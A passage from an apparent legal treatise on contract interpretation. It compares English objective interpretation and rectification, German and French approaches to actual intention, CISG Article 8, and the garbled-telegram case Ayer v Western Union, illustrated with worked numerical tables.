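### Ninety pounds at 10 per cent

The Supreme Court faced such a bargain in *Arnold (Respondent) v Britton and others (Appellants)* (2015). Ninety-one holiday chalets at Oxwich Leisure Park, in south Wales, were on 99-year leases from 25 December 1974. Each tenant had to pay "a proportionate part" of the landlord's expenses for services such as mending roads and mowing lawns, "the yearly sum of Ninety Pounds". The sum rose by "Ten Pounds per Hundred" every three years in the first 70 leases and every year in the last 21. Four of the 70 tenants later agreed to yearly increases.

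With yearly increases, the charge in year *n* is £90 × 1.1^(*n* − 1). With three-yearly increases, the exponent is the number of complete three-year periods that have passed. Counting from 1974 gives these figures:

| Year of the lease | Charge with yearly increases | Charge with three-yearly increases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £90 | £90 |
| 25 | £886 | £193 |
| 50 | £9,605 | £414 |
| 75 | £104,064 | £886 |
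| 99 | £1,025,004 | £1,900 |

vLex's *Extreme Service Charges* also gives the figure of £1,025,004. The court's summary gives a lower figure, over £550,000 by 2072, because it is based on a lease granted in 1980. A lease that starts six years later has six fewer increases, which cuts the final charge by more than two-fifths.

The tenants under the 25 leases with yearly increases argued that the rising sum was only a ceiling, and that below it they owed a fair share of what the landlord actually spent. They lost by four to one. Lord Neuberger, who gave the leading judgment, thought the clause clear. Its first half described what the payment was for, and its second half fixed the amount, which avoided disputes about the real cost. Inflation had run above 10 per cent for several years in the 1970s and much of the 1980s, so the clause could be seen as a gamble by both sides. If prices had kept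 rising by 10 per cent a year, the initial £90 charge would have kept its real value, and with faster inflation the tenants would have gained. Neuberger held that a court must judge commercial sense as matters stood when the parties made the contract. It should not depart from the natural meaning because the outcome was disastrous, or to rescue a party from imprudence or poor advice.

Lord Carnwath, dissenting, found the two halves of the clause in tension, because a fixed sum may bear no proportion to the expenses. He thought the landlord's reading so commercially improbable that only the clearest words could justify it.

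The majority's point about inflation explains why a tenant in 1980 might have signed, although few people would bet on inflation staying at 10 per cent for most of a century. It does not explain why four tenants changed to yearly increases between 1998 and 2002, when inflation was around 3 per cent. The majority enforced their agreement despite calling it "extraordinary".

The better defence of the result is that a reader who suspects a mistake must also be able to tell what the parties meant instead. In *Mannai* the lease supplied the right date, but the chalet tenants could not point to an equally obvious correction. The drafter might have intended a ceiling, increases every three years as in the older leases, or a charge that followed prices. A ceiling was an unlikely candidate, since one that rises to a million pounds hardly limits the charge. *Arnold v Britton & Ors* (McCormick, 2015)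 summarises Neuberger's approach as allowing a court to depart from the natural meaning more readily when the words are unclear, but not to search for drafting flaws to justify doing so.

Some lawyers thought that *Arnold* had retreated from *Rainy Sky v Kookmin Bank* (2011), in which the Supreme Court let judges choose between rival meanings by asking which was more consistent with business common sense. In *Wood v Capita Insurance Services Limited* (2017), the court disagreed, holding that the two decisions "were saying the same thing". It said that judges may use close reading of the text and attention to context together. The text will often be enough for a long contract negotiated by skilled professionals, while the background will matter more for a short, informal one. But professionals also produce muddled clauses, because they run out of time or cannot agree on anything more precise.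 A judge may start with the words or the background, as long as he checks each proposed reading against the rest of the contract and its commercial consequences.

That fairly describes the test in all these cases, though judges applying it can still differ widely. Hoffmann's reader was quick to suspect a mistake in the investors' form, though Lloyd and the whole Court of Appeal had found an acceptable meaning in it. Neuberger's reader was slow to suspect one in the chalet leases. Under *Wood*, the quality of the drafting helps a judge decide how readily to suspect a mistake, but judges may disagree about that too.

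### Correcting the document

English courts exclude the parties' negotiations from what the reasonable reader is taken to know, so that reader may know less about the deal than the parties did. A party who wants to use the negotiations to prove a shared meaning can ask for rectification, by which a court corrects a written document that mistakenly fails to record what the parties intended. 33 Bedford Row's *Rectification (Collatory Case)* quotes the conditions from a 2002 judgment: the parties had a common intention on the point, they expressed it outwardly, it lasted until they executed the document, and the document failed by mistake to reflect it.

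In *Chartbrook v Persimmon Homes* (2009), Hoffmann gave "common intention" an objective meaning, although the phrase seems to refer to what two people actually thought. His remarks were not needed to decide the case. As CMS's *Court of Appeal lays down new test for rectification of contracts* explains, he would have asked what an impartial observer who knew the background and the parties' communications would have concluded about their intention. Evidence of what either side had actually been thinking would not count.

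The Court of Appeal declined to follow him in *FSHC Group Holdings v GLAS Trust Corporation* (2019). According to Gatehouse Chambers' *Rectification Rectified* (2019), FSHC, the parent company of a large group, had agreed in 2012 to provide security for a corporate acquisition by assigning the benefit of a loan. An oversight came to light in 2016, and the parties executed deeds to provide the promised security. But the deeds also placed onerous new obligations on FSHC, as the headnote to ICLR's *FSHC Group Holdings Ltd v GLAS Trust Corpn Ltd* (2019) records. According to the law firm Wiggin, the trial judge found that each side had intended the deeds only to provide the missing security, and that their communications showed they both understood this. FSHC won at trial and on appeal.

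The Court of Appeal distinguished two situations. If the parties had already made a binding contract and the later document fails to carry it out, a court can correct the document to match the contract. If they had no earlier contract, the party seeking correction must prove that both sides actually had the same intention when they executed the document, and that there was an "outward expression of accord", meaning that each side understood from their communications that the other shared the intention.

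Suppose a landlord and a tenant exchange emails that an observer would read as settling on a rent review every five years. The emails are not yet a contract. The tenant means five years, but the landlord has misread the emails and means three, and both sign a lease that provides for three. Under Hoffmann's test, a court would change the lease to five years, although the landlord meant what he signed. Under *FSHC*, it would leave the lease alone because the parties never had the same intention.

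The *FSHC* rule is easier to justify. When both sides meant the same thing and knew it, neither can complain if a court holds them to it, whatever the document provides. When their intentions differed, the court has to choose between the impressions given by some emails and by a signed lease, and people generally treat a signed lease as the final version. Hoffmann's test would have spared courts from hearing parties testify about their own past thoughts, which nineteenth-century judges worried would tempt parties to lie. Requiring an outward expression of accord reduces that danger, since a party needs communications to support their story. The requirement also means that a landlord and tenant who both privately intended five-yearly reviews, but never let each other know, cannot have a lease for three-yearly reviews corrected on this ground.

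## Whale meat and marble tiles: actual intention in civil law and international sales law

When the parties to a contract meant the same thing but used the wrong words, an English court may have to correct the document before it can enforce what they meant. A German court can reach the same result by interpretation alone. The best-known example is a case about the sale of 214 barrels of meat.

On 18 November 1916 two traders agreed on the sale of barrels of meat that were aboard the steamer *Jessica*, at 4.30 marks a kilo. Their contract described the goods as *Haakjöringsköd*. Both thought this Norwegian word meant whale meat, but it means shark meat, which is what the barrels contained. When the barrels reached Hamburg, a central purchasing company from Berlin confiscated them and paid the buyer much less than he had paid the seller. The buyer said that whale meat would have been exempt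 and sued the seller for the difference, 47,515.90 marks.

The seller had delivered what the contract literally described, but the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest civil court, ruled for the buyer on 8 June 1920. In its judgment, which the University of Texas School of Law publishes in English, the court treated the parties as if they had written "whale meat", because both had intended to contract for whale meat and had merely used the wrong word. The shark meat was therefore defective, and the buyer could rescind the sale and recover the price less what the purchasing company had paid him. German lawyers call this principle *falsa demonstratio non nocet*, or "a false description does no harm".

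The court could instead have held that the parties had made a contract for shark meat, which the buyer could undo because he was mistaken about an essential characteristic of the goods. Section 119(2) of the Civil Code allows this, but the buyer would have had to act promptly and, on the wording of section 122, compensate the seller for having relied on the contract. Under the court's actual reasoning, the buyer owed nothing because the seller had failed to perform.

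A Norwegian fishmonger would have read the contract as one for shark meat. There was no reason to apply that reading, because neither party had relied on it. But the buyer won only because the lower court had found that both parties meant whale meat, a finding the Reichsgericht considered beyond doubt. If the seller had known what the word meant and intended to sell shark meat, the court would have needed another way to decide what the contract required.

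### The recipient's standpoint

The wording of the German Civil Code suggests that actual intention always comes first. Section 133 requires a court to find "the real intention rather than adhering to the literal meaning", as translated in Edward Elgar's *Smits Contract companion test*. Section 157, translated in *Title 3. Contract*, adds that courts must interpret contracts as good faith requires, with regard to customary practice.

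Yet Hellwege's *Objectivity and Subjectivity in Contract Interpretation* says a German lawyer would be surprised to hear this approach called subjective. German courts distinguish between declarations that take effect without reaching anyone, such as a will, and those a person must communicate to someone else, such as an offer or an acceptance. The author's actual intention carries more weight in a will. An offer or an acceptance also affects the recipient's legal position, so a court asks how a reasonable person in that position would have understood it, in light of good faith and common usage.

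The court must also be able to attribute that understanding to the person who made the declaration. It may look at negotiations, later conduct, trade usage or anything else that shows what the parties intended when they contracted, if both knew or could have known of it. A German judge, like an English one, would therefore disregard Anna's kitchen.

Actual intention overrides a reasonable recipient's understanding when both parties meant the same thing, as in the whale meat case, and also when the recipient knew what the speaker meant. Hellwege illustrates the second exception with a variation on that case. A seller wants to sell whale meat but mistakenly uses the Norwegian word for shark meat. The buyer wants shark meat and learns of the seller's mistake during the negotiations. The contract is for whale meat, although the buyer meant shark and the document says shark. The reasonable person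 standard protects recipients from intentions they could not detect, and this buyer knew what the seller intended.

These rules combine two rival theories from the nineteenth century. Supporters of the will theory looked for the parties' true joint will, but they presumed that it matched the words, and anyone who denied this had to prove that *both* parties had meant something else. Supporters of the declaration theory replied that nobody can discover the true will, so only the declaration counts. Hellwege argues that the two camps disagreed more about explanations than about results. Both accepted that standard terms could bind a customer who did not know their contents, which the will theory could not easily explain. They also accepted that a shared meaning prevails over the wording, which the declaration theory could not explain.

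In practice, German courts still decide most cases on the text. A judge may presume that a written contract is complete and that its words have their ordinary meaning. A party who claims that the negotiations point to another meaning has to prove it. Otherwise, the ordinary meaning stands.

### Leaving a contract made by mistake

In German law, a speaker's private intention also matters after the court has interpreted the contract. Under section 119(1), a person who was mistaken about the content of his own declaration may avoid (undo) it if he would not have made it had he known the facts and considered the matter sensibly. He must do so without undue delay once he discovers the mistake, and he loses the right after ten years. The section does not require the mistake to have been reasonable, but section 122 obliges him to compensate the other party for relying on the declaration, within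 the same limits that apply when the other party takes a joke seriously.

Interpretation has to come before avoidance. If the recipient knew what the speaker meant, the contract already has that meaning, and the speaker has no reason to avoid it. He needs to avoid the contract under section 119 only when the recipient's reasonable understanding has prevailed over his own.

If the parties never agreed on a point they needed to settle, section 155 upholds the rest of their agreement only if they would have made it without settling that point. The parties to a cotton sale would hardly have contracted without settling which ship's cargo was being sold, so a German court would probably have released the buyers in Raffles from the contract, as the English court did.

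### Common intention in France

France revised the contract law in its Civil Code in 2016, for the first time since 1804. Under Article 1188 (vLex, *Article 1188, Code civil*, 2016, in French), a court must interpret a contract according to the parties' common intention rather than stop at the literal meaning of its terms. If the court cannot discern a common intention, it adopts the meaning that a reasonable person in the same situation would give the contract. The first rule is almost identical to the 1804 text, but the reference to a reasonable person is new to the Code.

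French lawyers connect the search for common intention with the autonomy of the will, the principle that people should owe only what they actually agreed to. *Observations on the Reform of the French Law on Contractual Interpretation* describes two practical consequences. French courts correct a wrong word through interpretation, so French law has no separate doctrine of rectification. The courts also consider almost any evidence of intention, including negotiations, later conduct and what a party told outsiders.

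The comparative lawyer Simon Whittaker pointed out that parties to a French civil case do not give witness statements about what they intended, and that judges decide on a file of documents. He thought it ironic that courts professing to look for actual intentions take no direct evidence of them.

French courts also attributed intentions to parties who may never have had them. In a 1985 case before the Paris Court of Appeal, a loan agreement gave the borrowers "an exemption (franchise) of one year" from interest. The borrowers argued that they owed no interest for that year. The bank replied that interest built up during the year and only fell due afterwards. The court ruled for the bank, reasoning that banks lend to earn interest and that the borrowers could not realistically have expected an interest-free year. The court thus decided what the borrowers should have understood, and would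 have reached the same result even if they had sincerely expected to pay nothing.

In another case, a director had promised not to take "similar employment" with a competitor in a certain region for a year. He then took the same position in a company he had just set up. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, upheld a decision that he had broken his promise, because a narrow reading of "employment" would have defeated the purpose of the clause. Before 2016, judges usually justified such results by presuming that the parties had actually intended a coherent and effective contract. Critics called this artificial, and the reformers responded by adding a reasonable person test to Article 1188.

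Another new provision, Article 1192, favours the text by providing that clear and unambiguous terms are not open to interpretation. The Cour de cassation treats interpretation as a question of fact and leaves it to the lower courts, unless they distort a clear and precise term. Taken literally, Article 1192 would have worked against the buyer of the whale meat, whose contract contained a clear Norwegian word. The problem is probably small in practice, because judges can usually find some ambiguity once they consider the context.

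### How subjective are these systems?

Lawyers in Britain often contrast their own objective approach with a subjective one on the Continent. The Scottish Law Commission, a public body that recommends law reforms, drew this contrast, and Hellwege wrote partly in reply. He found that Scottish and German courts use nearly the same formula, a reasonable third person in the position of the parties.

The two sides read the same model law differently. The Draft Common Frame of Reference, a set of model rules for European private law, lists a shared intention first, then an intention known to the other party, and then the understanding of a reasonable person. The Scottish commission concluded from this order that the draft was subjective. German authors start with the reasonable person's understanding, because it decides most disputes, which involve neither a shared nor a known intention.

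The UNIDROIT Principles, model rules for international commercial contracts, have the same structure. Under Article 4.1, the parties' common intention governs. If that intention cannot be established, the contract has the meaning that reasonable persons of the same kind as the parties would give it in the same circumstances. The comparative lawyer Stefan Vogenauer calls the first rule the exception and the second the norm. He thinks the conflict between the two approaches rarely matters, because courts use the same evidence to find an actual intention and to find a reasonable understanding.

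His point is strongest where courts hear the same evidence. But *Observations on the Reform of the French Law on Contractual Interpretation* objects that French judges are allowed to use the negotiations to interpret a contract, while English judges are not. If the best evidence of what the parties meant is in their earlier letters, the two judges could read the same clause differently.

Hellwege agrees that the difference is real but denies that it makes continental law subjective, because a reader who has seen the negotiations is still a reasonable third person, only better informed. He also finds the usual reasons for excluding negotiations weak. Lawyers already must check whether any of their clients' letters are admissible, so a more open rule would not obviously cost more. Parties who want a court to ignore their negotiations can agree on that in the contract. Someone who later acquires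 rights under the contract, and finds them smaller than the text suggested, can turn to the person who transferred them.

The last answer is the least convincing, since the person who transferred the rights may have excluded liability or have no money. Hellwege replies that a buyer who accepts such an exclusion accepts the risk, but under the English rule the buyer would not face that risk. His broader claim is more convincing: civil law systems begin with actual intention, and in most disputes they end up applying a reasonable-reader standard much like the English one.

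### Article 8 of the sales convention

The CISG, the United Nations convention on international sales, applies when the buyer and seller have their places of business in different member countries. Its rule on interpretation had to suit lawyers from both traditions. Article 8, which Birch (1998), in *MCC-Marble Ceramic Center, Inc. versus Ceramica Nuova D'Agostino, S.p.A*, quotes in full, gives a court this procedure:

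1. Take a statement or other conduct of one party and ask what that party intended by it.
2. If the other party knew of that intention, or "could not have been unaware" of it, the intention governs.
3. If not, ask how a reasonable person of the same kind as the other party would have understood the statement or conduct in the same circumstances.
4. In answering either question, consider all the relevant circumstances, including the negotiations, the parties' established practices, usages and anything they did afterwards.

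The words "of the same kind" mean that if the other party imports tiles, the reasonable person is a tile importer, not a lawyer or an ordinary member of the public. Under the CISG, a statement is interpreted from the recipient's standpoint, as in German law, whereas the UNIDROIT Principles use a reasonable person who resembles both parties.

"Could not have been unaware" is stricter than the American "reason to know". It covers a trader who claims to have missed what was in front of him, but perhaps not one who failed to draw an inference. The difference matters less because the speaker's meaning prevails anyway at the third step if a reasonable trader would have drawn the inference.

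### The form from Bologna

Birch wrote for the federal appeals court whose territory includes Florida. In October 1990 Juan Carlos Monzon, the president of a Florida tile retailer called MCC, visited a trade fair in Bologna and agreed to buy tiles from an Italian manufacturer, D'Agostino. Monzon spoke no Italian. He negotiated with Gianni Silingardi, D'Agostino's commercial director, through Gianfranco Copelli, a translator who was also D'Agostino's agent. They agreed orally on price, quality, quantity, delivery and payment, then recorded these terms on one of D'Agostino's printed order forms.

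The form was in Italian. Directly beneath the space for Monzon's signature, it stated that the buyer knew of the conditions on the back and expressly approved them. One of those conditions required the buyer to complain of defects by certified letter within ten days of receiving the goods. Another let D'Agostino suspend or cancel its contracts if the buyer paid late.

MCC later sued D'Agostino for failing to fill orders in 1991 under a further supply agreement. D'Agostino replied that MCC had not paid for earlier deliveries and counterclaimed for the money. MCC answered that those tiles were of poor quality and that the CISG let it reduce the price. There was some evidence that MCC had complained, but it had never done so in writing, so the conditions on the back of the form would have defeated its case.

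MCC therefore argued that the conditions were never part of the deal. Monzon swore in an affidavit that he had not intended to accept them and that D'Agostino had known this. Silingardi and Copelli, who had dealt with him for D'Agostino, supported him in their own affidavits. The trial court thought these statements made no difference even if true, and gave judgment for D'Agostino without a trial.

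The appeals court reversed that decision. Birch accepted that no interpretation of the printed conditions could help MCC, because it wanted to remove them altogether. But Article 8 covers conduct as well as statements, and signing a form is conduct. If D'Agostino's representatives knew that Monzon did not intend his signature to approve the conditions, his intention governed.

Monzon's ignorance of Italian did not help MCC. Birch found it "nothing short of astounding" that an experienced businessman would sign a contract in a foreign language and expect to escape terms he could not read. Without the affidavits from D'Agostino's side, the court would have asked how a reasonable seller would have understood the signature. MCC would then have lost, because a seller who watches a buyer sign above a sentence approving the conditions will conclude that the buyer approves them.

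Birch presented this inquiry into intention as a departure from American practice, citing *Lucy v. Zehmer* and Holmes. He overstated the contrast, because Lucy could enforce the sale of the farm only if he believed Zehmer was serious, and under section 201 of the *Restatement (Second)* a meaning that both parties share governs in America too.

The decision also departed from American law on the parol evidence rule, which bars a party from using an earlier agreement to contradict a final written contract. Birch held that the rule does not apply under the CISG, because Article 8 directs courts to consider the negotiations. Under the domestic rule, MCC would first have had to show that the parties did not intend the back of the form to be part of a final statement of their terms.

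David Moore, in a law review note that Birch discusses, argued that the parol evidence rule was compatible with the convention because the rule discourages perjury and so promotes good faith. Birch replied that many member countries had rejected the rule in their domestic law, and that traders needed one law they could rely on everywhere. Traders who want their document to be final can add a merger clause, which cancels any earlier agreement that the document does not contain.

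Moore's worry was reasonable in this case. D'Agostino called Silingardi a "disgruntled" former employee, and a man with a grievance can easily swear that he knew what the other side was thinking. MCC had won only the chance to prove its account at trial. Birch left Silingardi's credibility to be decided there, adding that whoever decided the facts might find it "simply too incredible" that experienced merchants had signed a contract without meaning to be bound. MCC had also placed several later orders on D'Agostino's forms, and the affidavits did not cover the parties' intentions about all of them.

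### An order for vests

Suppose Clara, who owns a shop in Hamburg, emails Dean, a clothing manufacturer in Ohio: "Please supply 400 grey wool vests at $40 each." Dean replies, "Confirmed, 400 vests." A vest is an undershirt in British English and a waistcoat in American English, and Dean makes both.

The CISG would ordinarily govern this sale. The table also gives the likely results if the parties had excluded it and chosen German law, French law or the domestic law of an American state. In every row except the first, Clara means undershirts and Dean means waistcoats.

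| Invented facts | German law | French law | CISG | American law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both mean undershirts, but Dean's clerk writes "waistcoats" in a formal contract that both sign | Undershirts | Undershirts | Undershirts | Undershirts, if the court hears evidence against the text or corrects the document |
| Dean knows that Clara means undershirts, and she does not know that he means waistcoats | Undershirts | Probably undershirts | Undershirts | Undershirts |
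| Dean has no clue to Clara's meaning, but she has seen his catalogue, which calls waistcoats "vests" | Waistcoats, but Clara may avoid the contract and compensate Dean | Waistcoats, unless the court annuls the contract for mistake | Waistcoats | Waistcoats |
| Neither has any clue to the other's meaning | Probably no contract | Unclear | Probably no contract | No contract |

When both parties mean undershirts, the laws differ only in how Clara can prove it. An American judge who regards the signed contract as final may refuse to let earlier emails contradict the word "waistcoats". Clara would then have to ask the court to correct the document, much as she would in England.

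When neither party has any clue to the other's meaning, the German and CISG rules interpret each message as its recipient understood it, so the order and the confirmation do not match, as with the two ships called *Peerless*. Article 1188 is harder to apply because it refers to a reasonable person "in the same situation" without specifying whose situation. A French court might choose one reading based on the price or the purpose of the order. If it could not, a party who wanted to get out of the contract could rely on the rules about mistake, which allow a court to annul a contract when the mistake concerns an essential quality of what a party was to provide.

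The catalogue case produces the largest difference in money. Suppose Clara discovers her mistake after Dean, who expected a profit of $5,000, has spent $3,000 on cloth he cannot reuse. Under American law she is in breach if she refuses the waistcoats. If Dean cannot sell them to anyone else, she owes him $8,000 for the cloth and the lost profit. Article 8 of the CISG gives her no right to withdraw either. Under German law she can avoid the contract at once and pay him only the $3,000 for the cloth. She cannot insist on undershirts, because section 119 releases her from the order but does not oblige Dean to accept the one she meant to place.

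## The garbled telegram: four justifications for holding people to appearances

Clara and Dean chose their own words, but Ayer, a lumber dealer in Bangor, Maine, was held to a price he never quoted. He telegraphed a customer in Philadelphia to offer 800,000 laths, the thin wooden strips that hold plaster to a wall, at "two ten net cash", or $2.10 a thousand. The telegraph company dropped the word "ten", so the offer arrived as $2.00. The customer accepted by telegraph at once.

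The two men discovered the error when they exchanged letters, but the customer insisted on the lower price. About two weeks later Ayer shipped the laths at $2.00 and sued Western Union. The market price was ten cents a thousand higher, which made his loss $80.

The company raised two defences. The first relied on the form on which Ayer wrote his message. The form advised senders to have messages telegraphed back for comparison, at an extra charge of half the regular rate, and limited the company's liability for an unrepeated message to the price of sending it. Judge Emery, in *Ayer v. Western Union Telegraph Co* (1887), held this limit void because the public depended on telegraph companies to be careful. The second defence was that the garbled message did not bind Ayer, so he need not have sold at $2.00.

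Emery found that question hard because either answer could hurt an innocent person. It seemed unjust that a telegraph company's mistake could force a seller to accept a lower price, but a buyer might already have resold the goods in reliance on the message. Emery placed the loss on the party who had chosen the telegraph, because a person making an offer can choose how to send it, while the recipient has to deal with whatever arrives. Business would also suffer if recipients could not safely act on the messages they received. The rule does not protect a recipient who had reason to suspect an error, and it does not cover forged messages, because the supposed sender of a forgery has not used the telegraph. Ayer recovered his $80 with interest.

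The Philadelphia customer was not a party to this lawsuit. Ayer needed the court to find that the garbled offer bound him, because otherwise he had given the $80 away. Neither side therefore argued for the sender's freedom for its own sake, which makes the decision a little weaker as authority on what senders owe recipients. Still, Emery could cite a Georgia case with nearly the same facts, in which an offer of turpentine "at sixty-four" arrived as "at sixty" and the court held the sender to sixty. The Supreme Judicial Court of Maine (1923) cited *Ayer* a generation later.

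An English court had reached the opposite result in *Henkel v. Pape* (1870). The buyer ordered three rifles by telegraph, but the clerk sent "the" instead of "three". The two sides had earlier discussed an order for fifty, so the seller sent fifty. The court held the buyer liable for only three. Story explains in *A Treatise On The Law Of Contracts* that, under the English rule, a telegraph company that transmits a message wrongly is not acting as the sender's agent, so the sender is not bound. Scotland adopted the same rule in 1871. A note in *Harvard Law Review Volume 1* compared *Ayer* with *Henkel* and reported that American authorities agreed with *Ayer*.

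The objective theory does not settle which court was right, because each case involved two sets of words, one handed in at the first office and one delivered at the second. To choose between them, a court has to ask why appearances should bind anyone.

### Appearances as evidence

One justification is that private intentions are easy to invent and appearances are the best proof of real ones. On this view, the objective theory is a rule of evidence, and it became more necessary when nineteenth-century reforms let parties testify. Solan defends this view in *Contract as Agreement*, observing that judges who profess the objective theory often justify it by writing that plain language is the best evidence of what the parties intended. The Arkansas Supreme Court required a "meeting of the minds" and "objective indicators" in the same sentence. Toomey (2026) takes the same view in *Zombies, AI,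 and the "Objective" Theory of Contracts*, in an argument about contracts made by software.

The legal scholar Todd Rakoff, whom Solan quotes, makes the argument by comparing errors. A court that ignores private intention gets the case wrong when someone really did mean something unusual, but one that considers it can be fooled by a well-rehearsed liar.

Suppose that in 1,000 disputes one party claims to have meant something other than what the words conveyed, and that 20 of these claims are true. A court that rejects every claim makes 20 mistakes, while a court that hears the testimony, recognises every true claim and believes one false claim in 20 makes 49. The second court does better only if it believes fewer than one false claim in 49. But if 200 of the claims are true, rejecting them all produces 200 mistakes and hearing the testimony produces 40. The argument therefore depends on how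 often people really mean something unusual and on how well they lie.

Ayer's case avoids this problem because he wrote "two ten" on the company's form before any dispute arose. Judge Richard Posner, whom Solan also quotes, would exclude a party's unsupported account of his own thoughts but admit evidence that is harder to fake, including how the parties behaved before they disagreed. The form is good evidence of that kind. If appearances matter only as proof of intention, the form shows that Ayer never offered to sell at $2.00, and *Henkel* was right to hold the buyer to three rifles.

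This justification no longer applies when someone proves a contrary intention beyond doubt, yet much of the law still holds people to appearances in that case. Hand would have enforced the usual meaning even if twenty bishops had proved that a party meant something else, and the Virginia court held Zehmer to his word even on the assumption that he was joking. Solan accepts that evidence cannot explain every such case and adds a second explanation.

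### Reliance

The second explanation is that the hearer relied on what the speaker said. The rule of estoppel stops someone from denying what he has led another person to believe. Solan calls the two-part test that the courts applied to Embry and Lucy "formation estoppel" because it stops the speaker from denying a commitment. The test doesn't require the hearer to have spent money or changed his plans.

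But if the purpose is to protect reliance, it is odd to protect people who have not yet relied on anything. Emery wrote that a buyer might have resold the laths, but his opinion mentions no resale by this buyer. If the buyer had not acted on the telegram before he learned of the error, he lost only the hope of paying ten cents below the market price.

The gap is wider in *Cobaugh v. Klick-Lewis* (1989), a Pennsylvania case that Solan discusses. For a tournament, a car dealer put up a sign at a golf course promising a new car to anyone who scored a hole-in-one at the ninth hole, and forgot to take it down afterwards. Cobaugh then made the shot. The court held that the offer still stood, noting that there was no reason to think he knew it was meant only for the tournament. He probably gave up nothing by believing the sign, since he would presumably have played the hole anyway. His reliance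 explains why his belief mattered, but it doesn't explain why he should get a whole car.

In 1929 the legal scholar Clarke Whittier criticised the first *Restatement* for giving full contract damages in cases like this. If the speaker had made an innocent mistake, Whittier would have compensated the hearer only for losses caused by relying on it. He would have kept full damages for hearers whom the speaker had deliberately misled. Solan wants courts to reconsider the proposal.

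Suppose the customer had resold all the laths at $2.05 before he learned of the mistake. If Ayer refused to deliver, the customer would have to buy replacements at $2.10 and would lose $40. Compensation for reliance would cover that loss, leaving him no worse off than if the telegram had never come. Full contract damages would be $80, the difference between the market price and the contract price, which would cover his loss and give him the $40 profit he expected. If he had not resold the laths or otherwise acted on the telegram, he would get nothing under Whittier's approach but still $80 under the ordinary rule.

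One argument for the ordinary rule is that a buyer who thinks he has his laths stops looking for others, and may find it as hard to prove the opportunities he missed as Embry would have. This argument is weaker for a trader who learns of the mistake within days.

German law adopts nearly all of Whittier's solution. Section 120 of the Civil Code treats a declaration garbled by a messenger like one made by mistake, so the sender can get out of the contract in the same way as Clara could. Under this rule, Ayer could have refused to ship at $2.00 and would have owed only what the customer had lost by believing him.

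### Consent and promise

Neither evidence nor reliance easily explains why a contract binds as soon as the parties make it, even if everyone knows that one of them has changed his mind and the other has not yet acted. Promise theories offer an explanation. In *Contract as Promise* (1981), the legal philosopher Charles Fried argued that contract law enforces the moral duty to keep one's word. A person who promises uses a shared convention to invite someone else's trust, and wrongs that person by breaking the promise. On this account, *Ayer* is hard to defend as enforcing a promise, because Ayer never promised to sell at $2.00. If he had to accept that price, the reason must be something else, such as fairness to the buyer.

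Randy Barnett offered a different justification in *A Consent Theory of Contract* (1986). In his view, a contract transfers rights, such as the ownership of some laths or a claim to someone's work. These rights form a public system that lets people know what they may use and what they must leave alone. The system would fail if the rights depended on thoughts known only to the person who had them. A person therefore transfers a right by manifesting consent, which normally binds him whatever he was thinking.

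In a passage that Solan quotes, Barnett also objected that a subjective rule would give the promisor an option that the other side would not have. She could enforce the deal if it turned out well, or produce evidence that she had meant something else if it turned out badly.

The consent theory can allow for private codes. Barnett argued that the law protects people who rely on appearances, and that two people who both know the appearances are misleading do not need this protection. Judge Frank Easterbrook also accepted such codes, but added that the parties may not use a secret meaning in ways that harm strangers, such as the brokers' creditors in *Hotchkiss*.

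The only price the customer could see was $2.00, but under this theory that supports Emery only if Ayer was responsible for the appearance of consent. A forged telegram would have looked exactly the same, and no one would claim that the victim of a forgery had consented to anything. Emery treated garbled messages differently from forgeries because Ayer had chosen to use the telegraph. Ayer also knew from the company's form that mistakes happen. He arguably accepted the risk of a mistake, but that is not the same as consenting to a particular price.

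*Contract as Exchange* objects more generally that theories based on will, promise or agreement concentrate on the mental and verbal acts surrounding a contract, although much modern contracting is anonymous and takes place on a mass scale, on terms the market sets. Someone persuaded by this might pay less attention to what Ayer had agreed to and more to how a rule would affect the many other people who send and receive messages.

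### Incentives

If liability is meant to prevent mistakes, it should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Emery relied partly on this reasoning when he pointed out that the proposer could have chosen another means of communication. But both parties and the telegraph company can take precautions.

The amount in dispute is not always the right measure of the harm. If Ayer has to sell at $2.00, his customer gains the $80 that Ayer loses, so the error transfers money without wasting any. Shipping forty-seven unwanted rifles is wasteful because someone has to pay to send them back, and the seller may miss other sales in the meantime.

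Suppose that a garbled order wastes $60 on average and that one message in 200 is garbled. The expected waste is then 30 cents a message. A message costs $1, so repetition at half the rate costs 50 cents. Only the half-rate charge comes from *Ayer*, and the other figures are invented. Three precautions are available:

- The sender can pay for every message to be repeated, which reduces errors to one in 2,000.
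- The receiver can send a $1 query about any order that looks odd. One order in fifty does, and the queries catch four-fifths of the errors.
- The company can have a second clerk check each message for 5 cents, which catches half the errors.

| Precaution | Cost per message | Expected waste remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 cents | 30 cents |
| Sender has every message repeated | 50 cents | 3 cents | 53 cents |
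| Receiver queries odd-looking orders | 2 cents | 6 cents | 8 cents |
| Company checks every message | 5 cents | 15 cents | 20 cents |

On these figures, the receiver should query odd-looking orders and bear the loss if he does not. That matches Emery's exception for receivers who have reason to suspect a mistake.

The answer changes if garbled messages look normal. Ayer's customer saw a price less than 5 per cent below the market, which was hardly suspicious. To catch such errors, a receiver would have to query every message, spending $1 each time to avoid 30 cents of expected waste. The company's check is then the cheapest precaution.

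The answer changes again if a garbled order would waste $600, which makes the expected waste $3 a message. Repetition reduces the total to 80 cents, while the company's check reduces it only to $1.55. The sender should now pay for repetition, and he usually knows better than the company how much depends on his message. Repetition is worth its price once the potential waste exceeds about $111.

The incentive argument can therefore favour the sender or the receiver, depending on the facts. It also shows a weakness in Emery's reasoning. The sender's choice of the telegraph is a good reason to hold him responsible if he could just as well have written a letter, but a poor one if the receiver had asked for a reply by telegraph or if both traders did all their business that way.

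A court also has to consider who can recover from the company. In *Playford v. United Kingdom Telegraph Co.* (1869), an ice merchant received an offer of 27 shillings a ton although the sender had offered 23. Parsons, in *The Law Of Contracts*, reports that the court did not let him sue the company, because its duty to take care arose from its contract with the sender. Many American courts, unlike Emery, also upheld the term that limited liability for unrepeated messages. In *White, Washer & King v. Western Union Telegraph Co* (1882), a federal court in Kansas required a sender to prove gross negligence and held that a simple mistake in transmission was not enough. These rules combine as follows:

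| Rules in force | Does the garbled message bind the sender? | Who can recover from the company? | Who usually bears the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine after *Ayer* | Yes | The sender, if the company was at fault | The company |
| The rule in *Ayer*, but with the company's limit on liability upheld | Yes | The sender, but only the price of an unrepeated message | The sender |
| England after *Playford* and *Henkel* | No | Not the receiver | The receiver |

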